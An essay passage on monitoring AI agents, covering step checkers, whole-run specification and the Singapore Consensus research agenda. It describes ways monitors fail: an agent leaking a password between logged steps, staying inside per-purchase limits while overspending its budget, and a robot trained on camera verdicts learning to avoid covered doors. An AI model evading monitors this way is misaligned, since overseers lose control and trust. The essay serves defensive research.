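Agents seem to recover from rejections better than Sah and colleagues claim. In their own breakdown, agents completed 21.3% of conversations with neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7% of those with rejections alone, and 7.7% of those with both. The two set-ups with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the one without.

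The exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents, because the models tested failed most tasks even without restrictions, and much stronger ones now exist. The gap in the checker's instructions would matter for a strong model too. Sah and colleagues propose closing it with an ordinary program that rejects any customer or order number that didn't appear in an earlier tool result. The program would need a record of the whole conversation, but it wouldn't have to judge whether a number looks plausible.

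### Why safe steps don't add up to a safe task

Even a good check on single steps becomes unreliable over a long task. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.1% chance that the agent does something unsafe and the check misses it. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.001%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the check has a blind spot for one kind of action, the misses will cluster in tasks that need that action, so fewer tasks will go wrong, but those that do will contain more violations.

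Some tasks go wrong even though every step passes a perfect check. An agent with a budget of £100 might spend £120 on three purchases of £40, each within a limit of £50 per purchase. A step check also covers only the actions an agent takes, so it won't detect that an agent booked a replacement hotel but never cancelled the original booking.

### Specifying whole runs

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, argue that engineers should specify an agent's whole run, as they do for other software. The instructions, tools and memory of an agent together form a kind of program, and its run becomes a log of events. Requirements are then statements about the log. The left column gives some of their examples, and the right column what a monitor would have to remember to check them:

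| Requirement | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|
| Authenticate a customer before retrieving the customer's order | Which customers the agent has authenticated |
| Never use a permission after its withdrawal | Withdrawn permissions |
| Use each confirmation code only once | Used codes |
| Stay within the budget | The total spent so far |
| Give a helper agent no permission that its parent lacks | Every agent's permissions |

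In their main example, an agent handles a refund. It looks up the order, learns that the customer hasn't sent the item back, checks the returns policy and tries to issue the refund. The refund request is correctly written and the amount may be right, but the log contains no evidence that the item has arrived, so the monitor blocks the payment. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Blocking works here because the mistake can still be fixed. Once an agent has paid out money or sent an email, the monitor can only stop it from going further and call a person.

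Before the agent runs, engineers can find some problems by checking its instructions against its tools. For example, if none of the tools can show whether a returned item has arrived, the monitor will block every refund.

Facts in the log can also go out of date. An agent may check someone's calendar at the start of a long conversation and book a meeting an hour later, when the person is no longer free. The monitor should therefore require the agent to check the calendar again before booking.

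One of the harder problems Barke and Murali identify is that the same run can produce different logs. Suppose an agent reserves a file and passes it to a helper, which reserves it again, and a rule forbids reserving a file twice without releasing it in between. The run obeys the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the helper starts, but breaks it if the log records that release after the helper finishes. Both logs are reasonable, so engineers have to specify how the log is written as carefully as they specify the rules.

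A log can also omit relevant actions. If it records only when an agent reads or sends emails, the agent could leak a password some other way between those steps without breaking any rule about them. Permitting only listed actions would prevent the leak, but would also block harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

Some requirements use terms such as "busy intersection" or "rotten food", which only a learned model can judge. The monitor may apply its rule correctly to a wrong judgement. Barke and Murali know of no general framework for reasoning with terms that a model may misjudge. Their essay sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a finished system.

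### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report says current methods can't give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. It calls for research that would put numerical limits on the chance of dangerous behaviour, as engineers already do for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

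Much of the proposed work concerns what surrounds the model. The report suggests proving properties of the code that AI systems write, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the measures that contain it. These are ordinary programs with definite rules, so they are much easier to verify than a large network. The report also recommends building systems from smaller verified parts and developing verifiable models of how AI systems affect their surroundings.

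A companion report recommends gathering evidence throughout an agent's use that it still has the properties its developers checked before release. Agents that keep memories between sessions can drift away from those properties without retraining. The report recommends checking new information before it enters long-term memory, and saving earlier versions of the memory so that operators can restore them. According to the report, the monitoring must also run independently of the agent and must not rely on the agent's own reports.

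The main report warns that training an AI system on a monitor's verdicts can make the monitor less reliable. If the inspection robot loses a point whenever a corridor camera sees it enter a private office, it may learn to use doors the camera doesn't cover instead of learning to stay out of offices.
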